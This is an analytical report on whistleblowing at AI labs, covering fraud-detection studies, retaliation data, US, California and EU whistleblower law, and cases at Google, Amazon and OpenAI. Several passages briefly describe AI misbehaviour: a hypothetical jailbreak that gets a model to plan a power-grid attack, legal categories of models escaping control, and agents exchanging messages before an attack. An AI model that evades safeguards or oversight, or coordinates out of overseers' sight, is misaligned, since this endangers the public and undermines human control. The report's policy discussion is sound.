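A regulator or a court can act only after somebody discovers a problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who does. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought against US companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that looked frivolous, including those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first revealed the alleged fraud.

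| Who exposed it | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators other than financial ones | 13% |
| The media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, account for some of the rest. The media's share rises to 24% if frauds with larger fines and settlements get more weight.

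Employees are good at uncovering fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. Their true share may be higher than 17%, since a reporter who seemed to uncover a fraud alone may have had a secret tip from an employee. The researchers credited the media only when an article mentioned no source, so they would have counted Frances Haugen's leak from Facebook as an employee's disclosure.

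Money also made a difference. Someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for several other possible differences between health care and those industries. AI labs now have government contracts too, so an employee who could prove that a lab had cheated the Pentagon might qualify for a reward, but thinking a model is too dangerous to release would not be grounds for one.

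The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. This is mildly encouraging for the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which also relies on outside auditors. But financial auditors had detailed accounting rules to check against, and the accord isn't legally binding.

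The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed. If employees are good at noticing a certain kind of fraud but too frightened to report it, that fraud may never appear in the figures. The study also contains little about what companies did differently after the exposure.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Insiders seem to make an authority's investigation more effective once it has begun. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined government records of whistleblower complaints with US enforcement actions against companies that had misreported their finances. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid higher penalties, guilty executives got longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

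An earlier draft covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. To separate the whistleblowers' effect from the seriousness of the offence, the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the number of executives involved. Their estimates depended a good deal on how they did this. One draft, summarised by JD Supra, put the additional penalties at more than $16 billion, and another put them at about $21 billion, or 30% of all penalties in the sample.

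The draft with the lower figure also found that whistleblowers lengthened the whole process by ten months on average, perhaps because they gave investigators more to check. The process could still have started earlier. But in ten months, an AI lab could replace the model an insider complained about.

Whistleblowers may be more common in the worst cases, where penalties would have been high anyway, and the researchers could adjust only for aspects of seriousness that appear in the records. The sample also includes only companies that had already faced enforcement. This matters more to anyone deciding whether to complain, because the study can't show how likely a complaint is to lead to any action. A complaint with no public outcome, like the one OpenAI's whistleblowers made to the SEC in 2024, wouldn't be in the sample.

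### Internal reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) gives executives reason to worry if their company's hotline receives no complaints. Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The reports date from 2004 to 2017, according to an article by Welch in Security Magazine, and concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation.

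Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits later. In figures that NAVEX published, hotline use one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements. If use follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average uses its hotline more than roughly five-sixths of other companies do.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a high number of internal reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the company has more problems. Some executives had told them their goal was zero reports, which a company can reach quite easily by not telling employees about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it.

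Good managers may cause both the busier hotlines and the fewer lawsuits, because they encourage staff to speak up and also give people fewer reasons to sue. The hotline itself might then add little. Companies with busier hotlines were also older and more profitable. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotlines and so has an interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Even if hotlines do prevent lawsuits, the typical report is about a colleague's misconduct, which management usually wants to stop. An AI researcher who thinks the whole company is moving too fast is complaining about management's own strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he was warned for taking his security memo to OpenAI's directors, was making that kind of complaint. The figures for theft and harassment are very weak evidence about such cases.

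### Activism by AI researchers

Research on AI labs has had far fewer cases to study. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of efforts by AI researchers and engineers to influence their employers, one another and their governments, a period that included the protests against Project Maven at Google. Belfield attributed the community's successes to its coherent shared culture and to the strong bargaining position of people with scarce skills.

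The review is now mainly useful as history. It interprets a small number of campaigns using two theories, one about communities of experts and the other about how workers organise and bargain. It can suggest why those campaigns succeeded, but not how often campaigns succeed in general. Belfield thought the prospects for further activism were uncertain.

Later events at the labs support part of the explanation. OpenAI's staff had both advantages in November 2023, but they used them to bring Altman back and oppose the directors who had raised concerns.

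Google's classified contract in 2026 is harder to explain with the theory. Relatively few employees signed the letter against it, but they included senior AI researchers, whose skills were still scarce. Scarce skills give employees little leverage if management doesn't expect many of them to leave.

### What carries over to a few private labs

The finding about who discovers problems probably applies even more strongly to AI labs than to the companies in the fraud study. Analysts, short sellers and shareholders exposed many of those frauds, and they mostly study listed companies, which have to publish detailed accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have been privately held, so fewer outsiders have had the information or incentive to examine them, which leaves employees to discover more of the problems. If the labs list their shares, more outsiders will examine them, but an analyst who can spot suspicious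 revenue figures may not be able to tell whether a model is safe.

The Russian finding about shared norms also seems likely to hold, since it doesn't depend on share prices or Russian law. It fits what happened at OpenAI, which dropped its threat to former employees' equity soon after the press exposed it. Hardly anyone will defend a secret contract that threatens people's savings. Complaints about military work or the pace of AI development should achieve less, even if they are equally well reported, because the public and even the labs' own staff disagree about those issues. A complaint that a lab lied about either one should achieve more, because nearly everyone objects to lying. An insider who can show that a lab broke its own promise is therefore in a better position than one who argues that the promise was too weak.

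Share prices are a poor guide to the pressure on a fast-growing private lab. Its shares don't trade every day, and a 1% fall would mean little to a company growing as fast as OpenAI. Still, King and Soule's results suggest which protests are most likely to put pressure on a lab. Investors reacted most when protests involved workers or consumers, and labs depend heavily on both. They reacted less when a company was already constantly in the news, as the leading labs are. A document that nobody has seen before could affect a lab much more than another letter repeating familiar worries, which may have little effect.

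The results about enforcement depend on having a law to enforce. US securities law has produced penalties of many billions of dollars, so an insider's evidence can add substantially to them. By contrast, even excellent evidence can't raise a penalty under California's SB 53 above its low maximum. Whistleblowers could still help an attorney general start sooner or support a case under a broader law, as some of the material did in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack.

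The hotline figures are the least useful for judging a lab. A company that doubles its staff in a year should expect more reports even if nothing else changes, so outsiders would need the number of reports per employee. They would also need to know how many reports concerned the models.

More data won't fully solve these problems, because the few leading labs react to one another. If the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements also led Anthropic to drop its similar terms, a study that treated the two concessions as independent would count the same scandal twice.

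## What each route costs the insider

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in 82% of cases where a named employee exposed a fraud, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or sharply changed their duties.

Even an effective route is of little use if few insiders can bear the consequences of taking it. People who favour internal channels argue that complaining privately does an employee the least harm, because the employee keeps their job and their colleagues' goodwill. Critics reply that it also lets management identify the employee and punish them while nobody outside is watching. An insider's legal protection depends on whom they tell and whether the conduct they report is illegal.

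### What US law protects

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries, such as railways and food. Some of these laws cover dangers even when no one has broken a rule, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees report them.

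Employees of listed companies have some extra protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help them if they report securities fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. A Google engineer might be able to use the Act if the company misled investors about a model's safety. Anthropic's staff should gain the same protection if the company goes public.

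The main protection for most lab employees is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting a violation of any law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate. It doesn't cover reports to a newspaper or warnings about conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

Secrecy rules add to the risk. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to pay for a lawsuit to find out. Someone who discloses a trade secret can also be sued or even prosecuted. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but that immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a reporter.

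Labour law sometimes protects public statements. The National Labor Relations Act lets most employees act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to reporters. But the act excludes supervisors, and a fear that a model will harm strangers may not count as a complaint about working conditions.

### One concern, three recipients

Suppose an engineer in California finds that a user who gets round a new model's safeguards can make it plan an attack on a city's power supply. She expects such an attack would cause about $80 million in damage. Management adds a filter that she thinks anyone could evade, and keeps the launch date. Bullock and Arnold (2025) use a similar example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* and conclude that it's highly uncertain whether the company would be breaking the law.

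If an insider sends her results to a newspaper, no whistleblower statute protects her. The company can dismiss her and perhaps sue her for disclosing confidential material.

If she sends them to the state attorney general, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her. The law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, but its threshold is $1 billion, far above the $80 million here. LawAI also points out that SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person is directing the model.

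Sending the results to the board has the same drawbacks. It also may not be protected, since California law covers reports to "a person with authority over" the employee and doesn't mention directors in that provision, though a court would probably include them.

Her position is much stronger if the lab's published safety framework promised not to release any model with this ability until its safeguards had passed an outside test. Releasing the model would then violate SB 53, and any employee could report the violation.

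| Recipient | Lawful danger | Breach of the lab's published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | No protection | No protection |
| Attorney general | Probably none | Protection for any employee |
| Board | Probably none | Probably protection for any employee |

The engineer should therefore report the broken promise, even if the attack worries her more. Her job could still weaken her case. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers may argue that safety researchers who raise concerns were "merely doing their job" and so weren't whistleblowing. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, wants new laws to rule out that argument.

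### California's SB 53

For dangers that break no law, California's SB 53 protects only the "covered employees" who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury.

Besides meeting the act's threshold for casualties or damage, the danger has to come from a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
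- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This part of the act excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a Google or OpenAI employee who objects to a lawful military use of a model can't rely on it. LawAI also criticises the act's threshold because a danger to 49 people would fall below it, while New York's whistleblower law can cover serious harm to one person.

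Someone who uses the anonymous internal channel that the act requires gets monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. The act also doesn't clearly forbid a company from working out who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if only four people saw the test results.

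The rules on proof favour the employee. If a lab fires a covered employee a month after a report and blames poor performance, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The lab then must prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The lab may also have to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

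The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the main deterrent is the employee's lawsuit. Lawmakers removed contractors from the act during drafting. A California Assembly analysis lists this change alongside a cut in the maximum civil penalty for breaking the act's other rules, from $10 million to $1 million. From 2027, the attorney general must report each year on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed, which should give outsiders their first idea of how many people use this protection.

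### The European Union

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, anonymously if they wish. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the AI Office, which runs the tool, confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. The office should report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

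At first the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. Koivula and Koch explain that the directive forbids dismissal, demotion, lower pay and other punishments, and makes the employer prove that any harm to the whistleblower was unrelated to the report. It also protects contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

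The directive can protect someone who talks to the press, which neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 does. Under its article on *Public Disclosures*, a person can go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

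These rights apply only to reports of unlawful conduct, but the AI Act makes more conduct unlawful than US law does. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and hacking among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. An engineer in Paris might therefore be able to report a breach of the law using evidence that would show only a danger in California.

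The directive requires a working relationship governed by EU law, but most of the people who build these models work in California. Countries have also written the directive into their own law differently, often treating public disclosure as a last resort. It is unclear whether an insider can report a risk from a model that a lab uses only internally.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so the engineer's warning about the power supply could qualify.

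An insider could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress or people inside the company with authority to act. Bullock and Arnold note that disclosures to the media or watchdog groups would have no protection.

Under the bill, an employee punished for a report would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back and double the lost pay with interest. An engineer who lost $600,000 in salary over 18 months could receive $1.2 million before interest. The bill doesn't mention equity, which is often worth more than salary at a lab, so lawyers would probably argue over whether it's covered. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

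The bill has not become law. In June, 13 months after it was filed, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. There is no public sign that Congress has adopted them.

Support for the bill is fairly broad. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing it. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

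### What happened to people who objected

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He seems to have kept the money because the company backed down, but he couldn't have known it would when he refused. He now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after an internal dispute. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal group.

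Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research and reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google. In February 2021, probably because of the protest, the company announced new procedures for sensitive departures, but it didn't reinstate her.

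In April 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more later. It said they had disrupted colleagues' work and blocked access to its facilities, and that it had confirmed each person's involvement. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been nearby. Google kept the contract. Occupying an executive's office gives an employer a much easier reason to dismiss someone than signing a letter does.

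The Amazon designers Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa got more help from the law. They helped lead Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which organised an open letter and a walkout in 2019. The day before the walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. In April 2020 it fired both women after they criticised conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. Amazon said that it applied its internal policies to everyone and that the two had repeatedly broken them.

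The National Labor Relations Board's staff concluded that the firings were illegal. In September 2021, shortly before a hearing, Amazon agreed to pay the women's lost wages and to post notices telling staff that it couldn't fire them for organising. The settlement is binding, but it took 17 months, and the women did not return to Amazon. Their complaint succeeded with the board because it concerned working conditions, and they might have had no case if they had talked only about carbon emissions.

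A firing at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish an employer's motive. The company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI says it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues suspect retaliation but accept that almost nobody could prove it. The timing is suggestive, but a company can't be required to ignore a genuine complaint about an employee just because she recently objected to a product.

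Some people avoid dismissal by leaving first. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Famous objectors with rare skills can often find other work. A contractor who tests models for a few months has far fewer options, and an engineer on a US work visa usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

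### Subpoenas to critical nonprofits

In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI used its subpoena to ask about everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

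OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. That question is reasonable in a lawsuit against a competitor, but answering it doesn't require messages about SB 53. The Midas Project also said it had no connection with Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career.

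The subpoenas matter to insiders because nonprofits often help them find lawyers, reporters and one another. A former employee who confides in a campaign group now has to consider that the lab's lawyers may ask for the messages. Even a successful refusal takes money and time, which are scarce in a group with three staff.

### How common retaliation is

Estimates vary enormously, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions.

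The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an association for compliance professionals, surveys employees about misconduct they have seen at work. In 2020, 79% of US employees who said they had reported misconduct also said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and 22% in 2013. The survey counts milder treatment, such as being ignored by a supervisor, as well as dismissal. It relies on employees' beliefs about other people's motives, and the actual rate of retaliation is unlikely to have more than tripled in seven years.

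The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, found a lower figure in its 2010 survey, which about 42,000 of those employees answered. About a third of respondents who thought someone had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. Federal employees have legal protection that most lab staff lack, so the rate at labs could be higher.

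The 82% from the fraud study is higher still because it covers only employees who exposed major frauds and were named in the press. Their accusations threatened the whole company. A lab employee who says that executives are hiding a dangerous model is more like these employees than like someone who reports a colleague's false expenses.

In a 2005 meta-analysis of 26 samples covering 18,781 people, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found that retaliation depended more on circumstances, such as whether superiors supported the whistleblower, than on the whistleblower's personal characteristics. People who reported to outsiders tended to face more retaliation. This doesn't prove that going outside causes it, because many people go to a regulator or a reporter only after their manager has already retaliated against them.

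None of these studies measured retaliation at AI labs. They also leave out people who saw something wrong and kept quiet because they expected punishment, so a low rate of retaliation could mean that a company treats critics well or that only people with safe complaints speak up.

### What disclosure costs the organisation

Labs have good reasons to object to some disclosures. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a competitor could obtain a lab's secrets by hiring one employee. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These risks are a serious argument for sending technical evidence to an official or a director, but a much weaker one for keeping embarrassing facts secret, such as a missed test or a threatening exit agreement.

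Insiders also risk making mistaken accusations. An engineer may see that a safeguard is missing from one system and not know that another team has installed it elsewhere. The company then has to answer reporters or investigators, and a named colleague may be under suspicion for months. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard protects an engineer who makes an honest mistake, but it doesn't protect the colleague. Requiring certainty would be worse, because employees rarely have all the documents. However, a confidential investigation can clear the colleague while doing less damage than a public accusation would.

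Leaks can also lead management to share less with staff. In November 2019, after years of protests and leaks, Google cut its all-staff meetings from weekly to monthly. Pichai complained of "a coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company. Facebook made some internal discussion groups on safety private in October 2021, soon after Frances Haugen's disclosures. Some of its researchers lost access to work that might have helped them, and a later whistleblower would have had access to less material.

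Critics can fairly answer that both companies chose these restrictions, and that Haugen's documents helped the states win a $17 billion settlement. But at an AI lab the restrictions could be dangerous. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI team that noticed agents exchanging messages didn't understand what it was seeing. Dividing safety evidence among small groups to prevent leaks makes that kind of mistake more likely.
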